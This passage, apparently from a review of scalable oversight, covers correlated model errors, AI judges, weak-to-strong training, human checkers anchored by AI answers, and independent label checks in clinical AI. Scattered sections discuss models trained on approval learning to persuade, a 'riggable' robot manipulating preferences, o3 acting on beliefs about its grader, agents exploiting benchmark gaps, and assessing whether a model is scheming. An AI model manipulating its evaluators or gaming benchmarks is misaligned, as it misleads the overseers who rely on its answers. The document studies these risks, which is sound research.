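*C*ₒ is the observed agreement. For each question, it is the sum over all the options of *p*₁ × *p*₂, the probabilities that the two models give to that option, and CAPA uses the average over all questions. *C*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂, and each question has *n* options, then

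*C*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*n* − 1).

If two fully confident models each get 80% of four-option questions right, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 65.3% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. CAPA adjusts for accuracy because plain agreement would make any two accurate models look alike. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

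Goel and colleagues first looked at AI judges. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions, once as multiple choice and once as open questions, and had nine judges mark the open answers right or wrong without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects real quality, because more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

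Shared mistakes can cause this even if the judge does not favor related models. A judge that would give a particular wrong answer itself will accept that answer from any model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, since a judge will reject a correct answer to a question it would have got wrong. A weak judge is therefore especially likely to mark down a strong model on questions where that model has surpassed it.

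### Complementary knowledge

Goel and colleagues then ran weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Most of this correlation came from the accuracy gap between student and supervisor, and it weakened to −0.35 when that gap was held constant.

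They attribute the remaining effect to complementary knowledge, which is what the supervisor knows and the student doesn't. To look for it, they compared each student with a copy trained on true labels. When the supervisor was wrong and the copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it was drawing on its own knowledge. When the supervisor was right and the copy was wrong, the student was still right 42.2% of the time, which suggests it had learned from the supervisor. Part of the 42.2% may be luck, though, because a second copy trained on true labels would also avoid some of the first one's mistakes.

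| | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Everything that either the supervisor or the student trained on true labels got right | 89.2% |

The supervisors started out ahead because they had already been trained for the task. The students recovered 46% of the gap by the usual definition, and 33% when measured against the last row, which Goel and colleagues consider a better ceiling. All of this is correlational. Showing that similarity causes smaller gains would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that.

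### Whether models are becoming more alike

Models will have less complementary knowledge if they converge. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy, so the better models shared more of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend in two sets of models, one of 349 and one of 71, even after accounting for shared developers. In the smaller set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

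More recent results show that AI systems' errors overlap extensively, including in medicine. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients. All seven failed on the same 11 cases, and on one hip X-ray they all missed the same second fracture. Any two systems had the same result, pass or fail, 74.4% of the time, compared with the 66.8% that would be expected if their failures were unrelated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

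These studies show that models share failures, but not that more capable models share more of them. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which gave 12 models everyday reasoning problems with a trap in them, suggests that more capable models share fewer. The five most similar pairs all came from a group of weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) held capability fixed across 38 models and still found more shared failure than chance would produce, so something other than capability must contribute.

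The measurements are also in doubt, because two models will fail on the same questions if those questions are hard for every model, even if the two have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that adjusting for question difficulty greatly reduced the correlations between models and turned some slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had checked for this and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the same CAPA value can correspond to quite different underlying correlations at different levels of accuracy, which makes it harder to compare weak models with strong ones.

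The trend is therefore plausible but unsettled for the newest models. The dispute about difficulty matters more for explaining the trend than for supervision because, whatever causes the shared errors, a supervisor can't correct its student on questions they both get wrong.

### An accurate supervisor or an independent one

A weak supervisor is independent of its student in that the student has not influenced it. It may still share the student's mistakes, since the models that Burns and colleagues used had all learned from the same text. An AI-guided clinician may be far more accurate than a weak supervisor, but the AI has influenced her.

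Suppose a hospital's model misreads 100 scans out of 1,000, and the misread scans are exactly those with a certain kind of faint shadow. One doctor labels the scans unaided and is right 85% of the time on every kind of scan. A second doctor sees the model's answers first and is right 94% of the time overall, but she corrects only 45 of the model's 100 mistakes. A separate new model then trains on each doctor's labels and learns the most common label for each kind of scan.

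| | Unaided doctor | AI-guided doctor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels on the 100 faint shadows | 85 | 45 |
| Correct labels on the other 900 scans | 765 | 895 |
| Accuracy of the labels | 85% | 94% |
| Accuracy of the new model | 100% | 90% |
| PGR, with a ceiling of 100% | 1 | −0.67 |

The less accurate doctor's labels train a better model than the guided doctor's. Her mistakes are scattered, so the most common label for every kind of scan is still the right one. The guided doctor's labels are mostly wrong on faint shadows, so a model trained on them repeats all 100 of its predecessor's mistakes, including the 45 that the guided doctor corrected.

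The result depends on whether the guided doctor corrects more than half of the model's mistakes. If she corrected 60 of the 100, the new model would learn to read faint shadows properly from her labels too. Of the 100 cancers the AI missed in the earlier mammography illustration, readers found 71 when they worked alone and 39 when they saw its marks. If those cancers all looked alike, and unlike healthy tissue, a new model would learn to find them from the labels of readers who worked alone, but not from the labels of readers who saw the AI's marks.

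The guided doctor would be the better teacher if every scan were unique. The new model would have no similar cases to average over, so it could only copy each label, and 94% of the guided doctor's labels are right. Labeling without the AI also helps little if unaided doctors consistently miss faint shadows.

A new model can probably learn mistakes that doctors copied from an AI more easily than mistakes that doctors made themselves. A tired or interrupted doctor may misread a scan that she would have read correctly an hour earlier, and a model can't predict that error from the image. An AI's mistakes depend on the image, so a similar network can learn to reproduce them, just as the student in the science experiment could copy a supervisor built from the student's own features.

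A hospital could not use agreement with the model to tell which doctor teaches better. Li and Cai prove that, for the students they consider, even unlimited unlabelled data isn't always enough to determine whether a student will improve on its supervisor. A modest number of verified labels can be enough if they include the kinds of case in dispute.

Weak supervisors don't always stay independent either. In one of the methods that Wen and colleagues' human researchers tuned, the strong student learns to write critiques that help the weak supervisor choose its labels. The critiques may make the labels more accurate, but the supervisor then judges with its student's help, like a radiologist reading a scan that the AI has already marked.

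## People who check an AI after seeing its answer

A supervisor who reads a model's answer before judging it may learn something she didn't know, or may accept a mistake she would not have made alone. Radiologists who saw an AI's marks did both. Many people who check language models know less about the subject than radiologists know about theirs, and they have no later test, such as a biopsy, to show whether they were right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such people judge a model they know is usually, but not always, right.

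### Questioning a model that is right three times out of four

The first study recruited 192 people online. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

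Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy substantially, from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its direct answers. We can roughly reconstruct where they went wrong from the paper's figures.

| | Copying the model | Tossing a coin | Participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, of the 192 questions the model got wrong | 0 | 96 | 72 |
| Right, of the 576 questions the model got right | 576 | 288 | about 473 |
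| Overall accuracy | 75% | 50% | 71% |

The participants corrected fewer of the model's mistakes than coin flips would have, and they also rejected about 100 of its correct answers. The 72 corrections overstate their skill. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so there was no mistake to catch. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions will keep working, because a more capable model may be wrong without contradicting itself.

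Half of the participants had also read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other group did, and they were right more often when that answer was wrong. The second result comes from an unplanned analysis. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but the arguments did not significantly increase participants' improvement over their first guesses.

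The second study gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, for at least $840. For each question, participants read a long answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received a list of questions, generated by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. This is a simple kind of assisted critique, in which an AI helps a person look for flaws in an AI's work.

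The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert, so a better list might have helped.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. But their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points instead of 4 to 6. Two of them scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small to prove much, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, pathologists showed a similar pattern: their scores also moved closer together when they had an AI's grade.

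### Why research increased confidence in wrong answers

Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research than before it, even when the answers were wrong. This also happened in a later wave of the study, in which participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

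Some of this increase in confidence could be reasonable. Suppose each of GPT-4's answers makes ten claims, all true if the answer is right and nine true if it is wrong. A participant who starts out 75% confident checks three claims at random. If all three are true, which will happen with 70% of wrong answers, her confidence should rise to 81%. With the other 30%, she finds the false claim and her confidence should drop to zero. A careful checker's average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 57%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they must have misread some of what they found. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, whether or not its conclusion depended on that claim.

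Hiding the answer may not prevent this. A judge who can guess what the model would claim may still lean towards that claim, which Recchia and colleagues call an implicit consultancy effect. In their example, someone has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. She knows what the model claims and that it is usually competent, and her employer may hope she agrees with it.

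The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two top-scoring human checkers had done their research, but the resulting model did no better than GPT-4o did when asked the questions directly. In the first study, GPT-3.5 answered new questions while imitating each participant's way of questioning it. The best imitation raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, apparently because a long conversation led the model to reconsider its first answer.

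### Knowledge that the model lacked

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues tested people on exam questions from many subjects and reading comprehension questions about long texts. People who could talk to an unreliable model did better than the model alone or people alone. Participants said that cross-examining the model helped them.

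Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations went with worse answers on the exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This suggests a simpler explanation for part of the success: people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

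That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives her 47.5% alone. The model is right 60% of the time, whether or not she knows the answer. If she answers what she knows and copies the model otherwise, she scores 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. A later model that is right on 90% of the questions, including all the ones she knows, would score 90% with or without her.

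The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People may have talked for longer because a question was hard, and hard questions produce more mistakes under any strategy. On the reading questions, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy, so something else must explain the success there. But the reanalysis shows why a result from 2022 may not carry over to stronger models. The advantage may have depended on participants knowing things that the model didn't, as a weak supervisor with complementary knowledge does.

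### When training rewards persuasion

Unlike these experiments, RLHF trains the model on people's verdicts, so answers that persuade people earn a higher reward. In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval raised people's approval of a model's answers more than it raised the answers' correctness.

For example, if a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve of 90% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 70%. Training might teach it to present its wrong answers so well that raters approve of 70% of them. Its approval rate would then rise to 82% without any increase in correct answers. To reach 82% through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 84% of the time.

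Stuart Armstrong and colleagues described the general problem in 2020. They considered a learner that acts while it is still finding out what its goal should be. The learning process is uninfluenceable if the learner is finding out about something its actions can't change. It is riggable if the learner's actions can shift the goal it ends up with on average, meaning that the expected value of the learned goal, *R*, depends on the learner's way of acting, *π*.

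For example, a household robot gets one point for making its owner's preferred dinner well. It always makes pasta well, but succeeds with curry only 60% of the time. The owner is equally likely to want either. If the robot asks what she wants, its average score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If it first describes the pasta so temptingly that she chooses it 90% of the time, the average rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, even though its cooking hasn't improved. If she had written her choice on a note the night before, the robot could have read the note but not changed her choice.

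The example gets harder if the description actually makes the owner want pasta. In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied preferences that change in this way and argued that common training methods can reward a system for changing them. A developer who scores dinners by what the owner wants after the description rewards the robot for tempting her, but scoring them by what she wanted before it would penalise the robot for introducing her to a dish she is glad to have discovered.

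An AI can also influence its feedback without being rewarded for it. A pneumonia detector may sway the radiologist who writes the label, but ordinary training only fits the next model to existing labels and does not favour a detector whose marks are more convincing. The influence is still harmful, but it increases only if radiologists become more deferential or the detector happens to become more persuasive.

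A hospital could create such a reward by accident. Suppose it tries two equally accurate detectors on different wards and keeps the one that agrees more often with the final reports. It will tend to keep the one that radiologists find harder to contradict, and repeating this choice would favour persuasive detectors. RLHF makes this kind of selection on every batch of answers. A model that acts on beliefs about its grader, as the later versions of o3 did, might find persuasive answers even faster.

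### Clinicians who steer the AI

People also influence the AI. A doctor who asks a language model for a second opinion often includes her own. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the model's answer on 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study ran 21 configurations of eight language models, 20 times per case. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. It then repeated the task after reading a clinician's list, with instructions to do its own analysis.

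Once the models had the expert clinician's list, their answers moved strongly towards the clinician's. The share of answers with at least three next steps in common with the clinician's rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The models also included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Part of this gain must be copying, since the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis.

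When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often, on average, than they had alone. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while the rates for the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. The misleading lists also contained next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, including some that independent clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run.

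The researchers then had a simulated clinician argue with the models about the diagnosis. They measured how often a correct argument changed a wrong answer and how often a plausible but incorrect argument changed a right one.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected by a good argument | Right answers abandoned after a bad argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
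| GPT-5 with the most reasoning | 26% | 6% |

A doctor who persuades GPT-4o to agree with her has learned almost nothing about whether she is right. If she treats its agreement as a second opinion, she becomes more confident for no good reason, and the chart appears to contain two judgements when there was only one. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting is better, because a good argument changes its answer about four times as often as a bad one. But it also keeps most of its own mistakes when someone points them out.

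Some simple measures reduced the harm. Adding a statement that the clinician was unsure of her reasoning largely or wholly restored the models' ability to include the correct diagnosis after a misleading list. Another method kept only the next steps that a model recommended in more than half of its 20 runs. Across all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal steps they repeated from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also discarded about a fifth of the helpful ones. It worked because the models repeated many of the bad suggestions only occasionally. GPT-4o repeated some of them in most runs, so it still repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps after this filtering.

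Lopez and colleagues also recommend that doctors who use a conformist model ask for its diagnosis before entering their own. This prevents doctors from influencing the model's answer, but it means they read that answer before settling on their own. The study's cases had published answers and scripted clinicians. On a ward, the correct diagnosis isn't known in advance, and the doctor and the model may each be moving towards the other's mistake.

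### Judging alignment research

Alignment researchers may soon face this problem in their own work. If AI agents do much of the research, somebody has to decide which proposals are worth pursuing and what the results imply. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge which proposals are worth pursuing. They asked models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and compared the choices with those of experienced researchers.

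Researchers often disagree about proposals, so the labels were collected in stages. For each research question, four researchers scored several AI-written proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair only an estimated 53% of the time. After discussion, and counting only preferences held with strong confidence, this rose to 68%. The final test kept 92 comparisons with a clear gap in scores, on which estimated human agreement was 77%. The measure always compared researchers who had not talked to each other, so their agreement wasn't merely the result of persuading one another.

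The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time, and almost every model was close to chance. With so few comparisons, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. Its overall score implies that it matched only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

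A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said the model did little reasoning and had no web search. The labels are also opinions, like Gleason grades. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which proposal researchers would have learned more from.

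AI did much better in a test where experiments showed whether its ideas worked. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and development. A model designed experiments, received the results and planned the next ones, while a separate AI wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the best human expert attempts. Sherburn estimates that it would need less than half as much computing for experiments to match the experts' scores. The two tests used different models and tasks, so they don't isolate the cause. One possible reason is that a bad idea in *TasteVal* produced a bad result the model could learn from, rather than only disagreement with a panel, as in the other test.

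Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to depend heavily on judgements of the second kind. Their main concern is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a goal of its own. All the evidence for this estimate is indirect, such as results from an honesty test or an experiment on a weaker model. Someone has to decide how much each result reveals about a more capable model in use, and then combine the results.

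Combining studies can fail even if every study is sound. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new model is scheming, and ten papers each find a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers would have found the same results whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher. Another ninety papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

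People make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that automation could make it worse. Agents can produce far more papers than people can read closely, with more hidden connections between them. Agents may also make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. For instance, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. If agents also invent the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

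One response is to give agents only work that people don't have to judge. Anthropic built agents that each try to fix one known alignment failure in another model, and cites Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason for the design. The agents search the literature, propose a training method and use a benchmark to test whether it works. That step no longer depends on a fallible reviewer, but people still have to judge whether the benchmark measures what matters. Agents that try many methods against the same benchmark may also find one that exploits its gaps, just as a policy can exploit an AI judge's blind spots.

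### Debate and narrower questions

Another approach is debate, in which two AI agents argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. Its proponents hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. Recchia and colleagues credit studies by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024 with showing that debate produces more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not the consultants were right.

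In those experiments, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always deferred to it would have scored 50%. Real models are right more often than that, so deferring to them is harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which human judges using such a method did better than judges who only read the answer that a modern frontier model had chosen. Zachary Kenton and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 with weaker AI models as judges. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, but it helped when the model being checked was wrong, as the paired arguments did in Recchia and colleagues' first study.

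That may be the more important result for training data. A judge who, like the unaided doctor, is less accurate overall but corrects more of the model's mistakes can be the better teacher, as long as her own errors are scattered.

The effect of harder questions is less clear. In a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues, more capable judges did better in debates, while more capable debaters did not make the judges' task harder. But the difficulty of the questions stayed the same, so the better judges may have known more of the answers. Debate also suits claims that a judge can check one step at a time. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a safety assessment combines uncertain findings that may share the same flaw, and that existing forms of debate do not handle this satisfactorily. Breaking the assessment into parts would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole.

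Another approach asks people only what they are qualified to answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, start from the observation that a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can be sure that it is not heart disease. For a question with *K* possible answers, they pick one answer at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. The specialist doesn't need to see the AI's choice, so it can't sway her. If *q* is the share of cases in which the AI avoids the answer that a specialist has ruled out, its accuracy is

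accuracy = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

With four possible diseases, an AI that avoids the excluded one 90% of the time is right 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% of the time, and no specialist has to work out the diagnosis in those cases. But in this example, the hospital would need about four times as many exclusions as full diagnoses to measure accuracy equally precisely, and with 20 possible diseases it would need about 27 times as many. The specialists must also be right about what they exclude, and somebody must be able to list the possible answers in advance, which is rarely possible for a research proposal or a safety assessment.

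## Ways to keep an independent check

The specialists in the last example could rule out a disease without knowing what the AI had suggested. Hospitals can apply this principle more widely by collecting some judgements before the AI can affect them. They can also compare labels with a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and record which labels an AI influenced.

### Recording the first answer

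The simplest measure is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as pathologists did in one phase of Browning and colleagues' study. The software stores the first answer, shows the AI's, and then stores the final one. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the first answer gives the developer a label that the AI's suggestion for that patient could not have influenced.

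Storing both answers also lets the hospital measure the adoption rate, which Adam and colleagues had to assume. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a doctor 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On 1,000 yes-or-no cases, they will disagree about 140 times, and the model will be right in 95 of those. If the doctor switches to the model's answer in 70 of the 140, her adoption rate is 50%. The hospital can send only the 140 disputed cases for another test. But the doctor and the model will agree on about 5 wrong answers, which the hospital can't find by comparing their answers, and correlated errors would raise that number.

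Readers may also be less careful with their first answer when they know that the AI's will follow. One of Browning's pathologists recorded a suspicious area as benign for this reason. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which physicians detected significantly less when they expected AI support. A hospital could counter this by withholding the AI's answer in some cases without telling readers in advance which ones.

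In AI training, a rater can choose between two answers before reading an AI's critique of them. But if a model wrote the answers, she can't avoid its influence entirely, because she has to read them to judge them.

### A reserve of cases read without AI

Some tasks leave doctors no time to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In a colonoscopy, the AI draws boxes around possible polyps while the doctor is moving the camera. The alternative is to reserve a set of cases that doctors handle entirely without AI.

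The hospital has to choose these cases at random. If doctors choose, they may keep the AI for the difficult patients, and the two groups will no longer be comparable. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) gives an example of how much the mix of patients matters. At one hospital, a model for suicide risk had to flag about 19 patients for each one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. The figure rose to 136 when the hospital extended the model to a much broader population, but it was only 22 among the kind of patients the model had originally covered.

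The size of the reserve depends on the error rate *p* and the acceptable margin *d*. For a 95% confidence interval, the number of cases is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

With an error rate of 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09/0.0004, or about 864 cases. That is manageable if every case counts toward the estimate. But to estimate the share of cancers its readers miss, the hospital can count only women with cancer, and screening finds cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women screened.

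| Margin around a 10% miss rate | Cancers needed | Screens needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 138 | 23,000 |
| 2 points | 864 | 144,000 |
| 1 point | 3,457 | 576,000 |

A programme that screened 100,000 women a year and reserved 5% of them would need almost 29 years to reach 144,000, and would have replaced the AI several times by then. Davis and colleagues point out that small hospitals often have too few patients even to distinguish a deteriorating model from noise. They suggest that hospitals could monitor models jointly through existing networks for exchanging health records.

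The hospital could use far fewer images if it waited until it knew who had cancer. It could mix 864 mammograms from women with confirmed cancer with nine times as many normal ones, and have radiologists read all 8,640 without AI, which is about a seventeenth of the work. However, the set would leave out cancers that nobody has found yet, and radiologists may read differently when one image in ten shows cancer.

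Reading without AI took longer for the radiologist who outlined bleeding on CT scans, but it doesn't always. In *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) found no significant difference in time when two ophthalmologists marked signs of diabetic eye disease on 36 pairs of images with and without an AI's suggestions. With the suggestions, they confirmed significantly more lesions, mostly tiny bulges in blood vessels that are easy to miss. The AI probably helped them see real ones, but we can't tell from the higher count alone how many of the additional lesions were real.

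The closest equivalent in AI training is an evaluation set that people grade without AI. Developers can reach a large enough sample more easily, because they can write 864 questions of a rare kind instead of waiting for users to ask them. But they have to make sure that graders working from home don't consult a chatbot, and that the questions stay out of later training data.

### Checking against something other than opinion

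A later event or a different kind of test can reveal errors that both the clinician and the AI made, as interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) can in breast screening. The main weakness is that the AI can influence who gets tested. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, doctors tested only the 100 whom the AI flagged and missed 15 cases among the other 900.

Testing some unflagged patients at random would expose the problem. If the hospital tested 90 of the 900, it would find one or two cases on average and could estimate that the AI had missed about 15. Such small numbers vary a lot, and about one time in five the hospital would find no cases, so it would have to repeat the testing for months to get a reliable estimate. Random testing may be acceptable for a blood test, but not for a biopsy.

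Developers of language models have a better version of this check for tasks such as programming, where they can run and test the code in every answer. But the tests may miss some faults, and there is no equivalent test for good advice.

Where no such test exists, a developer can use a judge from a different model family. This should reduce the transfer of hidden traits, which Kim and Choi detected only between related models. It is less effective at catching ordinary mistakes, because models from different companies often give the same wrong answers.

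### Tagging the records

With these checks alone, a developer can't tell which of last year's records an AI influenced. Stummer (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems*, proposes a "Reification Circuit Breaker" to track this. When a clinician puts an AI's suggestion into a patient's record, the software tags the entry with the model's version, its confidence and whether the clinician changed the suggestion. The software then calculates the share of tagged entries in each new training set. If that share exceeds a threshold, which Stummer suggests initially setting at 15%, automatic retraining stops until someone has investigated.

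The design is untested, and Stummer knows of no hospital that uses it. Record systems may not provide the information it needs, and clinicians may feel that the tags put their judgement under surveillance. The tags could also miss the cases where the mammography results suggest the greatest danger. A radiologist who sees no mark on an image and records it as normal has not inserted any suggestion, so her entry might get no tag. Tagging every case where the AI's output was visible would close this gap, but in a programme like MASAI, where readers saw a risk score for every woman, the share of tagged labels would reach 100% immediately. The threshold therefore suits tools that doctors use only occasionally. The share also measures how many labels the AI influenced, not how many are wrong, and a small share overall could include nearly every case of a rare disease.

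A much older dataset shows how hard it is to add tags afterwards. *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2020) describes 21,837 heart tracings recorded between 1989 and 1996. The recording device's software wrote the first report for 31.2% of them, and Wagner and colleagues could identify these reports because they ended with the German for "unconfirmed report". But the hospitals had not consistently noted whether a cardiologist then checked them, so the team added a second field that marks a record as human-validated only when there is evidence for it. This left 26.3% of the records unmarked, although the team believes cardiologists checked many of those too.

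Wagner and colleagues divided the data into ten parts and kept records not marked "human-validated" out of the two they recommend for validation and testing. This is a sensible use of incomplete tags, but a human-validated label is not necessarily independent, because a cardiologist who confirmed a machine-written report had read it first. A researcher who wants labels free of the machine's influence should select the 67% of tracings for which a cardiologist wrote the first report.

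Developers of language models can tag labels by source more easily than hospitals can, because their software can record which judge produced each label. Like hospitals, though, they have difficulty tagging labels correctly when a human rater uses AI without telling anyone.

### Unaided skill can fade

A reserve of cases handled without AI shows what doctors do unaided on a given day. But if months of working with AI have changed how they examine cases, the AI has influenced their judgments on the reserve too.

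Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this at four endoscopy centres in Poland, which had introduced an AI that marks polyps and switched it on or off according to the date. The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
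| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A check that weakens like this can mislead, because a hospital that compared only the last two rows of the table would conclude that the AI had raised detection by 2.9 points. Detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced, though this difference was not statistically significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in some randomised trials, whose control groups included doctors who also used it.

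The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent searching. The patients differed too, although adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Detection rates fell the most at the centres where they had been highest, which could be partly a return to their usual level after a lucky period. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, so the growths that doctors missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones. In reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors described it as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

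Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after it, though the estimate is compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. When the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, the final rate was not significantly higher than the first. Some of these doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the final phase.

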